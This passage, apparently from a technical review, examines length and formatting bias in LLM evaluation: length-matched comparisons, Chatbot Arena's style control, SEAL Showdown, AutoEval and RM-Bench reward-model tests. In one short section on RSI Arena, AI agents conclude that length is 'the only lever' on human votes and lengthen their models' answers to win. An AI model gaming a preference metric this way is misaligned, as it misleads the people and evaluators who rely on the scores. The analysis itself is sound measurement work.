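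Matching lengths also doesn't fix every fault in the judge. In the 2024 version, Hu and colleagues also tested answers whose text was repeated three times. People preferred these to the matched references 0.7% of the time, but the judge preferred them 8.7% of the time. The published table omits this case.

### References that are too long for the question

A reference written to a word limit may be a poor answer to the question. To check for this, Hu and colleagues had five annotators rate 50 references from each length interval for confusion, redundancy and vague filler, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. Average redundancy rose from 1.33 in the shortest set to 1.57 in the longest, and no average for any of the three problems was higher. These ratings suggest the references were well written, but a clear, non-repetitive 900-word answer can still be far too long for a simple question.

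The AdapAlpaca paper's own case study shows a problem with matching lengths. Asked whether a tweet is offensive, the tested model writes roughly 600 words. People prefer the baseline's answer of roughly 200 words, while the GPT-4 judge prefers the longer one. When the model's answer is instead compared with a reference of similar length, people and the judge agree. But both answers in that comparison are needlessly long, so the result no longer penalises the model for writing three times as much as people wanted. A model that always writes too much would always be compared with references that are also too long, and it could win half of its comparisons.

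The intervals also stop at 1,000 words. Tsai and colleagues' full method produced answers averaging about 950 words, converting from characters at the AlpacaEval baseline's ratio. Many of those answers would be too long to match any of the five references.

### Using only the pairs that already match

An evaluator who doesn't want to write new references can discard pairs of answers whose lengths differ too much. For example, an evaluator comparing a new model with an old one on 1,000 prompts might keep only the pairs in which the longer answer is at most 10% longer.

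| Pairs | Number | Wins for new model | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 57% to 63% |
| Within 10% | 200 | 102 | 51% | 44% to 58% |
| Discarded | 800 | 498 | 62% | 59% to 66% |

The evaluator has discarded 80% of the pairs, which makes the interval more than twice as wide. The matched result is compatible with no advantage, but also with a win rate of 57%, which would be a clear improvement, so it would be wrong to report that the new model's advantage disappears at equal length.

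The advantage appears smaller among the matched pairs than among the discarded pairs. The difference is 11 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 19. The discarded pairs are the right comparison because the full set includes the matched pairs.

To estimate the matched win rate to within 3 percentage points, the evaluator would need about 1,070 matched pairs, or over 5,300 prompts if only a fifth of pairs match. The Wilson interval is more reliable than the usual formula for small samples or win rates near 0% or 100%, though in this example the two give nearly the same interval. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for its judge's win rates.

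A real comparison had much the same result. *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared two methods, GADMEC and Greedy, for answering questions from several retrieved documents. On computer science questions, GADMEC won 57.4% of all comparisons but 50.0% of those in which the answers' lengths were within 200 characters of each other, with an interval from 39.8% to 60.4%. On materials science questions, its win rate fell only from 58.9% to 56.1%. The paper suggests that length mattered less in materials science, but calls the difference between the fields exploratory. That caution is justified because the interval for materials science answers of similar length, 46.4% to 65.2%, also includes 50%.

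### How close the lengths should be

A tighter tolerance removes more of the length difference but discards more pairs. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) is an extreme case, though it matched prompts instead of answers. It paired mathematics problems with factual questions of almost the same token length, which left only 20 usable examples. A win rate based on 20 pairs would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

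A loose tolerance may barely control for length. *PerSo* (2026) tests whether models can tell which of two Reddit replies was more persuasive. To check for an effect of length, it removed the pairs in which the successful reply was more than 4.97 times as long as the other, leaving 167 of 200. Every model's accuracy fell modestly and the ranking hardly changed, so the paper concludes that length has a limited effect. But in the remaining pairs, the successful reply could still be almost five times as long as the other, so the check gives little evidence about how accurate the models would be on replies of equal length.

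The evaluator should choose the tolerance before seeing the results, as the GADMEC study did, and then report how the win rate changes with other tolerances. In that study, the computer science win rate was 53.3% for answers within 400 characters of each other, 50.9% within 100 and 44.8% within 50. An evaluator who chose the tolerance afterwards could have reported either a small lead or a clear deficit. Grouping all the pairs by the size of their word-count gap, as *JudgmentBench* (2026) does, also avoids relying on a single cut-off.

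The tolerance can be a ratio or an absolute difference. Under a 50-word limit, a 10-word answer matches a 60-word answer, although the second is six times as long. AdapAlpaca's intervals have the same problem with short answers, where a 5-word answer can be compared with a 195-word reference. In the top interval, the longer answer can exceed the shorter by at most 25%. A ratio works better across a wide range of lengths, but it's too strict for very short answers. A 10% limit, for example, rejects a pair of 8 and 10 words. A sensible rule might accept pairs whose lengths are within 10% or 10 words of each other.

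As with length buckets, matched answers can still differ somewhat in length under either rule, so the evaluator should report the average length difference across the matched pairs, with its sign.

### When the matched prompts are unusual

Whether two answers match in length depends partly on the task. Two models are likely to write translations of about the same length, but their advice on changing careers could differ by hundreds of words. A length-matched comparison can therefore test a different mix of tasks from an unmatched one.

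This could explain the whole drop from 60% to 51% in the example, without any length bias. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 prompts ask for translations, on which the models are equally good and each wins half. The other 700 ask for advice, on which the new model is better and wins 450 times, or 64%. If 186 of the 200 matched pairs are translations, the new model wins 93 of them. It also wins 9 of the 14 matched advice prompts, for a total of 102 out of 200, or 51%. Its win rate on advice is still 64%, but advice makes up only 7% of the matched pairs, compared with 70% of all prompts.

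To catch this, the evaluator should report the mix of tasks before and after matching. Weighting the matched pairs to restore the original mix gives 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 64% = 60%. But 14 advice prompts get 70% of the weight, and their win rate has an interval from 39% to 84%, so weighting can't make up for the missing data.

As with length buckets, the matched answers can be unusual because they tend to be the wordier model's shortest. They may be short because the model had little relevant content to give, in which case matching makes it look worse than it is.

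When few pairs match in length, *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) suggests prompting the models for shorter or longer answers. This produces more matched pairs, but it measures how well a model writes to a requested length, which may differ from how well it answers without a length instruction.

Matching and regression can also disagree on the same data. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) rechecked AlpacaEval comparisons using only answers within 25% of the baseline's length, and separately using a logistic regression on every prompt. With Anthropic's Haiku as the judge, the model Flash-Lite beat Flash on the matched prompts, but the regression ranked Flash higher. The regression result depends on the formula used, and the matched result depends on which prompts remain, so a disagreement like this is a reason to inspect the matched prompts before trusting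 either ranking.

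## Chatbot Arena: length and formatting in human votes

Dubois and colleagues checked AlpacaEval's length correction against votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers side by side. But these voters also tend to favor longer answers, and answers with lists and bold text. Since 2024 the site's operators have also published scores that adjust the votes for length and formatting, a method they call style control. The research group LMSYS launched the site in 2023, and it later became a company called LMArena, now Arena.

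### From votes to scores

Arena's scores come from a Bradley-Terry regression. In a reward model, the Bradley-Terry formula compares the scores of two answers. Here it compares two models, each with a single number for its overall strength. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the strengths of the models that wrote the left and right answers, then

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \ln 10\,(r_A - r_B)$$

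Arena multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000 to get the published scores. This puts the scores in the same range as chess ratings and doesn't affect the predictions. A model 100 points ahead of another should win 64% of the votes between them, and a model 400 points ahead should win 91%.

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* added four style features to the regression. These are countable surface properties of an answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The new regression is

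$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \ln 10\,(r_A - r_B) + \sum_f \gamma_f\, z_f$$

where $z_f$ measures how much more of feature $f$ the left answer has, and $\gamma_f$ measures how strongly that feature goes with winning. The regression estimates all the strengths and coefficients together, so one length coefficient applies to every model on the leaderboard. AlpacaEval fits a separate one for each tested model.

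Including the models' strengths matters because better models may also write longer, more heavily formatted answers. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, fitted a similar regression to about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government arena. When they didn't control for which models wrote the answers, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 29.1% higher odds of winning. When they did, its odds were 11.0% higher.

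### Why 20 extra tokens can matter a lot or a little

For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their sum:

$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, which are nearly the same length, the formula gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02. It gives 20/60, or about 0.33, when one answer has 40 tokens and the other has 20. The difference is 20 tokens in both cases, but it counts 17 times as much in the second. AlpacaEval's length term would treat the two pairs identically because it uses only the difference in length.

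The formula depends only on the ratio of the two lengths. It equals $\tanh\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log(f_A/f_B)\right)$, so it is a version of the log ratio that Stiennon and colleagues used in 2020, but it cannot exceed 1. An answer three times as long as the other gets 0.5, and one ten times as long gets 0.82. LMSYS then rescales each feature so that its coefficient shows the effect of a typical difference, one standard deviation.

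This works less well for formatting, where many answers have a count of zero. One header against none and 30 headers against none both give the maximum value of 1, but voters are unlikely to see those two differences as equally large.

### Formatting can stand in for length

LMSYS published the coefficients from three versions of the regression:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
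|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A length coefficient of 0.249 means an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has 28% higher odds of winning. Between two equally strong models, this raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, or about 43 rating points. If one model beats another 60% of the time with answers that are one standard deviation longer and otherwise similar in style, the regression predicts it would win only 54% of the time at equal length.

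Leaving length out more than triples the coefficient for lists, from 0.031 to 0.111. Voters' taste for lists is the same in both regressions, since the votes are the same. But longer answers usually contain more lists, so when the regression can't see length, the lists get the credit for it. As a rough approximation,

$$\gamma_{\text{lists}}^{\text{length left out}} \approx \gamma_{\text{lists}} + \gamma_{\text{length}} \times d$$

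where $d$ is how much longer an answer with one standard deviation more lists tends to be, given the same headers and bold text. The published figures imply that $d$ is about 0.32 standard deviations, since 0.031 + 0.249 × 0.32 = 0.111. An evaluator who reports that "users like lists" without controlling for length may therefore mostly be measuring how much users like longer answers.

The reverse substitution is much weaker, since leaving out formatting raises the length coefficient only from 0.249 to 0.267. LMSYS concludes that length was the dominant style factor and that formatting was secondary. That is true of the average vote, but formatting still mattered a lot for some models' ranks in 2024:

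| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

A model's rank depends on both the coefficients and how unusual its style is. Claude 3 Opus rose eight places when LMSYS controlled only for formatting, but two when it controlled only for length. Its answers probably had less formatting than is usual for their length. If so, controlling only for formatting would raise its score too much, almost as if its answers were short, which would explain why it dropped back to tenth once LMSYS also controlled for length. Ranks also exaggerate some changes, because models with similar scores can share a rank.

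### Emojis and tone

By 2025, many models on Arena were giving noticeably more cheerful answers. That April, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added the answers' emoji count and tone to the regression. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive.

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 |
| Headers | 0.0290 |
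| Lists | 0.0201 |
| Bold | 0.0135 |
| Emojis | −0.0039 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 |

Length had almost the same coefficient as in 2024, and it was still by far the largest. Emojis made practically no difference once the regression included tone. Without length and formatting in the regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose to 0.0419, so the tone coefficient can also reflect the effects of other style features.

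The extended controls lowered the ranks of Llama 4 Maverick Experimental and Grok-3, while Claude 3.7, which had a more subdued style, rose noticeably. The Llama result is useful because there is independent evidence about why the model had ranked so high. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that it was customised to optimise for human preference. Judging by the coefficients, length probably contributed more to Llama's fall than tone did.

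In the raw win rates, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat them 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that the second result comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asked for a harsh answer. Tone is part of answer quality on such prompts, but a tone coefficient averaged over all prompts would treat some of that success as style.

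### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, launched a competing leaderboard in September 2025. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally interrupts a conversation to show the user two anonymous answers, one from the model they were already talking to and one from a challenger. The leaderboard's regression controls for differences in length, number of Markdown elements (the notation behind headers, lists and bold text) and loading time. It also controls for any advantage of the model already in the conversation.

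The answer on the left won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the answer on the right, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. The two rates don't add up to 100%, presumably mostly because of ties. These are raw win rates, so part of the difference may come from better models writing longer answers.

The table shows how some ranks changed when Scale AI controlled for each feature separately and for all of them together.

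| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers on average and lost the most from the length control. OpenAI's o3 gained four places from the Markdown control because its API didn't consistently return Markdown, and Scale AI showed users whatever it returned. Removing the penalty for plain text seems reasonable here if o3 would have formatted its answers properly in OpenAI's own app.

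Users preferred slower answers. Scale AI hypothesizes that people subconsciously take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but it acknowledges that unmeasured factors could explain the pattern. Extended thinking could be one such factor. Claude models that use it respond more slowly than the ordinary versions and did better on the hardest prompts, so controlling for loading time can remove some of the credit for better answers.

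The report doesn't give the coefficients, so readers can't compare the strength of these effects with Arena's. Scale AI also uses the raw difference in token count, so it treats 500 versus 520 tokens the same as 20 versus 40.

### Style control in 2026

Style control began as an optional view and is now the default. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) dates the change to May 2025. Arena still publishes both versions of its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. In August 2025, however, the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary regression by default, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

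Arena has since used the same technique for biases that don't concern style. In March 2026 it began converting 10% of its one-to-one chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Users showed two new biases in these votes, favouring the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. When Arena started counting the votes on 12 May, it added a regression term for each bias. The term for position is much easier to defend than the one for length, because appearing on the left can't make an answer more useful.

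*RSI Arena* also estimates the style coefficients, but from far fewer votes. In autumn 2026, ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same starting point. People voted on the models in comparisons, and the agents used those votes to train improved versions for a second round. *RSI Arena* uses Arena's four features and estimates the coefficients separately for each round (95% intervals in brackets).

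| Feature | First round, 795 votes | Second round, 1,096 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

The estimated effect of length more than doubled between the rounds, while the effect of bold text vanished. But the four coefficients add up to similar totals, 0.68 in the first round and 0.73 in the second. Voters may have liked long, formatted answers about equally in both rounds, with the regression splitting that effect differently among the four features. With so few votes, the individual coefficients are not very informative.

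Some of the agents noticed the voters' preferences. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its training answers and its model's standing instructions to encourage longer responses. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, and its median answer length grew from 61 tokens to 508. Even with style control, its deficit against a reference model from Nvidia shrank from 207 points to 35.

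If style control removed the whole benefit of extra length, lengthening the answers alone should not have helped. But many of this model's original answers were probably too short to be useful (21% were under 150 characters), and the agent had three more days to fix other problems. A single length coefficient may also underestimate the effect of length for very short answers. Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% among longer ones.

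### AutoEval: a reward model trained on Arena votes

New models used to wait days for enough votes to get a score. Arena now offers AutoEval, which gives them a provisional score within an hour. It relies on a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes. The process has four steps:

1. Arena samples real prompts, each with an answer that another model has already given.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
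3. The reward model scores both answers, and the difference between the scores becomes a probability that the new model's answer is better. This probability counts as a fractional vote.
4. Arena combines these votes with human votes on the other models and computes the score.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scored the models released afterwards. These scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the models' scores from human votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time.

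Arena's description of AutoEval doesn't mention answer length or style control. Arena says it computes the AutoEval scores with exactly the same ranking methodology as the scores from human votes, so they may well include the style terms. But a reward model trained to predict votes will also learn the voters' preference for longer answers, and may exaggerate it, as Singhal and colleagues' reward models exaggerated the length preference in their training data.

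The style terms might not remove such an exaggeration, because most of the votes in the regression would still be human. The length coefficient would reflect how much people favour longer answers, and a wordy new model would keep any extra reward due to the reward model's stronger length bias. The high rank correlation suggests that any such error is small for most models. Comparing AutoEval's errors for models that write long answers with its errors for models that write short ones would be an easy and direct check.

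### Bias or preference?

LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational, so style control, like the earlier regressions, can remove credit for useful length. In its example, a model explains its steps on a reasoning question. The explanation lengthens the answer and may improve it, but style control deducts points for the length. Such cases also inflate the length coefficient, which affects every other model on the leaderboard, including those whose long answers are mostly padding.

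A more basic objection is that people may really prefer formatted answers, even when the content is identical. Headings and bold text can help a reader find the important part of a long answer. Zilinskas and colleagues cite Schneider and colleagues' (2018) meta-analysis of 103 studies, in which such cues helped people remember and apply what they had learned. Those studies concerned teaching materials, so formatting may not help as much in chat answers.

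The French votes partly support this view. Bold text was associated with 38.9% higher odds of winning on requests for advice, where it can highlight the main recommendations. On translations, where it has no obvious use, the estimate was −11.8%, and the interval included zero. However, the association was much weaker in longer conversations, at 7.4% higher odds compared with 30.1% after a single exchange. Perhaps voters rely on appearance until they know more about the models, but the users who continued a conversation may also have had different needs.

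If style control mostly removed bias, the adjusted rankings should agree better with capability benchmarks. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French rankings with seven such benchmarks and found that controlling for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven. The correlation with the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, fell from 0.717 to 0.703. Adding length and language features lowered it further, to 0.635. None of these differences is statistically clear, and agreement with benchmarks isn't the same as usefulness to people. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the adjusted ranking is more accurate.

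Rankings with and without style control can differ greatly. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. In the second round of *RSI Arena*, the Nvidia reference model and the best agent-trained model scored about the same after style control, at 1,054 and 1,061 points. But in 65 extra comparisons between the two, people chose Nvidia's answer 39 times and the other model's 18 times. Somebody choosing a chat assistant would have good reason to pick Nvidia's model. The adjusted scores are more useful to a developer who wants to know whether training improved the content of the answers, though some of the credit they remove may have been deserved.

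Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and stating what the adjustment removes. They also want arenas to randomly vary the formatting of answers while keeping their content the same, which would show how much the formatting itself affects votes. LMSYS had hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting in 2024.

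## Reward models tested on short, long and formatted answers

Experimenters can vary the style of answers on purpose much more easily when the scorer is a reward model, because it can score any text they write. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct sentence describing the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong, but lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

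RM-Bench tests reward models on more than 1,300 prompts. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, both written in the same three styles, and the reward model has to score every version of the correct answer above every version of the incorrect one. A preference for one style therefore can't help the reward model overall.

### How RM-Bench builds its pairs

Earlier benchmarks often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. Liu and colleagues mostly took both answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o:

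- For chat, they had GPT-4o insert a factual error into its own answer. Human annotators checked that the original was correct and the altered version was wrong.
- For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers to each problem and kept a correct one and an incorrect one, using known solutions or automatic tests of the code.
- For safety, they used harmless requests that sound alarming, where the wrong answer is a refusal, and harmful requests, where the refusal is correct. An uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers.

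GPT-4o's answers were long and formatted with Markdown by default. Liu and colleagues had it remove the formatting to make a plain version, then summarise that version to make a concise one. The table gives the average length of the correct answers in tokens.

| | Concise | Detailed, plain | Detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 | 351 | 423 |
| Safety | 25 | 172 | 385 |
| Mathematics | 319 | 500 | 720 |
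| Code | 503 | 628 | 664 |

The plain detailed version is almost nine times as long as the concise one in chat, but only 25% longer in code. Removing the Markdown also removed some content, although the instruction was to leave the content alone. The formatted safety answers are more than twice as long as the plain ones. In another Schrödinger example from the paper, the formatted answer describes the radioactive atom, the Geiger counter and the poison, but the plain one leaves them out.

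### Reading the three-by-three table

Each answer comes in three styles, so every prompt gives nine comparisons. RM-Bench presents the results in a table of accuracy, the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. In this invented example, the first figure in each cell is for a reward model that mostly follows style, and the second is for one that follows correctness.

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer plain | Wrong answer Markdown |
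|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer concise | 53%, 80% | 10%, 80% | 4%, 80% |
| Correct answer plain | 92%, 80% | 53%, 80% | 16%, 80% |
| Correct answer Markdown | 97%, 80% | 87%, 80% | 53%, 80% |

Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style. Normal accuracy is the average of the diagonal, where the styles match, and hard accuracy is the average of the cells above it, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The model that follows style gets 92% on easy, 53% on normal and 10% on hard, while the other model gets 80% on all three.

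The overall average doesn't show whether a model is biased towards elaborate answers or just guessing. A model that always picks the more elaborate answer scores 100% when that answer is better, 50% when the styles match and it has to guess, and 0% on the hard pairs, where the plainer answer is better. This averages to 50%, the same as guessing on every pair. Hard accuracy alone is misleading too, because a model that always picks the plainer answer would score 100%.

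We can roughly separate the two influences with log odds. Suppose correctness adds $c$ to the log odds of an answer winning, and a more elaborate style adds $s$. If $E$ and $H$ are the easy and hard accuracies, then

$$\log\frac{E}{1-E} = c + s, \qquad \log\frac{H}{1-H} = c - s$$

Here, $c$ is half the sum of the two log odds, and $s$ is half their difference. For the invented model that follows style, $c$ is 0.12 and $s$ is 2.32. For the other model, $c$ is 1.39 and $s$ is 0. This calculation treats all pairs as equally difficult, so the results are approximate, but they can be used to compare models with very different accuracies.

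### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the nearly 40 reward models in the 2024 paper, had a hard accuracy of 46.6%. Its results on safety prompts raised that figure considerably. Its hard accuracy was 34% on chat, 28% on mathematics and 31% on code, so in these domains it usually chose the wrong answer when that answer had the more elaborate style.

The strength of the preference also depended on the subject. Another model, internlm2-20b-reward, scored 92% on easy chat pairs and 24% on hard ones. In mathematics, it scored 65% on easy pairs and 67% on hard ones. A developer who looked only at the mathematics scores would have missed the model's very strong preference for style in chat.

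Scores have risen a lot since then. The table includes several models from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which were trained on millions of curated preference pairs, and BR-RM-Qwen-8B, a generative reward model (one that writes an assessment before judging). The scores for BR-RM-Qwen-8B come from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026). The last two columns show the results of applying the formula above to the published accuracies.

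| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | $c$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 1.64 | 0.79 |
| BR-RM, Qwen 8B | 91.7% | 87.3% | 76.1% | 1.78 | 0.62 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 2.67 | 0.81 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B, "40M" version | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 3.19 | 0.52 |

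Between the first row and the last, the gap between easy and hard accuracy fell from 42 points to 4, while $s$ only halved and $c$ more than tripled. The newest models seem to make fewer mistakes mainly because they are much better at recognising wrong answers, so their remaining preference for style rarely changes which answer scores higher. That preference could still determine which answer is chosen in best-of-N sampling when several are correct. RM-Bench can't test this directly because it never compares two correct answers.

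The strongest models now score above 90%. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an overall accuracy of 91.5% for its best version, slightly below the 92.8% it lists for Skywork's V2 Llama 8B model.

A high RM-Bench score is only weak evidence that a reward model will train a good policy. Liu and colleagues studied four reward models and the policies trained on them, and found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) between RM-Bench score and policy performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 for the older RewardBench. They used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, and another choice might have given a different result.

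### Raising hard accuracy at the expense of easy accuracy

A developer can raise a reward model's accuracy on hard comparisons without making it any better at recognising correct answers. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) started with a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B. They estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's performance on easy, normal and hard comparisons. They then chose weights for the training pairs intended to make the model better on hard comparisons and worse on easy ones, and retrained it.

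| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% to 65.5% | 73.2% to 74.3% | 29.9% to 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% to 73.2% | 52.2% to 52.9% | 29.1% to 29.4% |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 96.3% to 52.2% | 92.2% to 75.4% | 74.9% to 89.1% |
| All domains | 87.6% to 73.6% | 70.6% to 69.1% | 42.4% to 56.6% |

The chat result is close to what we'd expect if the method removed only a preference for style. Easy and hard accuracy converged at about 66%, and normal accuracy hardly changed. In code, the method had almost no effect.

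The correction went too far on harmless requests that sound alarming. These requests should get a full reply, but the retrained model often preferred a refusal. Wang and colleagues traced most of this error to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. The longer answer in these pairs was rightly preferred, since refusing a reasonable request is unhelpful.

A cruder version that weighted the training pairs by length alone overcorrected, leaving hard accuracy above easy accuracy. The main version lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 1.4 points, and the cruder version lowered it much more. Both versions need testing on other data, since Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench to choose the weights as well as to evaluate the result, and also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

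Explicit style penalties can have the same side effect. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) examines reward models that score several qualities separately and combine the scores. On easy pairs, the penalty for a long correct answer can outweigh its advantage in the other qualities, so the wrong answer scores higher.

### Correct solutions made two to three times longer

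Fein and colleagues found this kind of overcorrection in several recent reward models. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve each GSM8K mathematics problem 100 times, and picked one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The same model then added explanation and context to the correct solution, making it at least two to three times longer without changing the answer. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171 and the verbose correct ones 477.

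The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

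DeBERTa did no better than chance when the two solutions had similar lengths, so its 83.7% is not evidence of mathematical skill. It probably scored the verbose solution higher because of its length, and would presumably have done the same if the verbose solution had been wrong.

The Allen AI model could usually recognise the correct solution, but lost most of this ability when the correct solution was made longer. A reader's preference for shorter solutions can't justify choosing a wrong one over a correct one. Making the correct solutions more verbose lowered their log odds by 1.21 with the Allen AI model and raised them by 1.66 with DeBERTa. The newer model's penalty for length is thus about three quarters as large as the older model's bonus. Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to developers training the newer models on data curated to remove the preference for long answers.

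This experiment uses only part of the crossed design, because the wrong solution is always short. Its two conditions correspond roughly to RM-Bench's normal and easy comparisons. Adding verbose wrong solutions would help show whether the newer models penalize length itself. If they do, their accuracy should rise when only the wrong solution is verbose and return to about its original level when both solutions are.

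All three Skywork models were more accurate on RM-Bench's easy setting than on its hard one, which suggests they favour elaborate answers, yet they penalised the verbose GSM8K solutions. Both results can be right, because RM-Bench's detailed answers often contain more information than its concise ones, while the GSM8K rewrites stretch a solution that was already complete. A reward model could score detail higher and padding lower, which would be reasonable unless it led the model to score a wrong answer above a correct one. The benchmarks also cover different subjects, so a single figure for a model's "length bias" would leave out a lot.

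### Removing the length direction

Fein and colleagues' correction, as mentioned earlier, removes the direction in a reward model's activations that separates long answers from short ones. Here they built that direction, the probe $p$, from the verbose and concise correct solutions. If $h$ is the list of activations at the end of an answer and a bar marks an average, then

$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}} \rVert}, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

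Suppose $h$ had only two numbers, the first tracking correctness and the second tracking verbosity, and the score were the first minus half the second. A wrong concise solution with activations (2, 1) would score 1.5. A correct concise solution at (3, 1) would score 2.5, but its verbose version at (3, 4) would score only 1.0, less than the wrong solution. Removing the verbosity direction sets the second number to zero, so both correct solutions would score 3 and the wrong one 2. If the model added half the second number instead, the same operation would remove a bonus for length, which is why one method can correct both DeBERTa and the newer models.

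| Reward model | Concise, before and after | Verbose, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5%, 45.8% | 83.7%, 46.6% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2%, 75.3% | 67.7%, 69.8% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3%, 78.9% | 67.5%, 75.9% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9%, 84.5% | 71.0%, 81.4% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 81.2%, 81.9% | 56.2%, 75.5% |

The correction restored most of the lost accuracy in three of the four newer models. Skywork's Llama 8B model improved by only 2.1 points, which wasn't statistically significant. DeBERTa's verbose accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, which is the right result for a model that couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

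Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, though the Allen AI model lost 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues set 5 points as the largest acceptable loss. That limit is generous, since they say it roughly equals the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

On the same benchmark, the Allen AI model's pooled correlation between score and length rose from 0.369 to 0.441 after the correction. A successful correction would raise this correlation if the model had been penalising long answers too heavily, so an evaluator can't conclude from the rise alone that the correction made the length bias worse.

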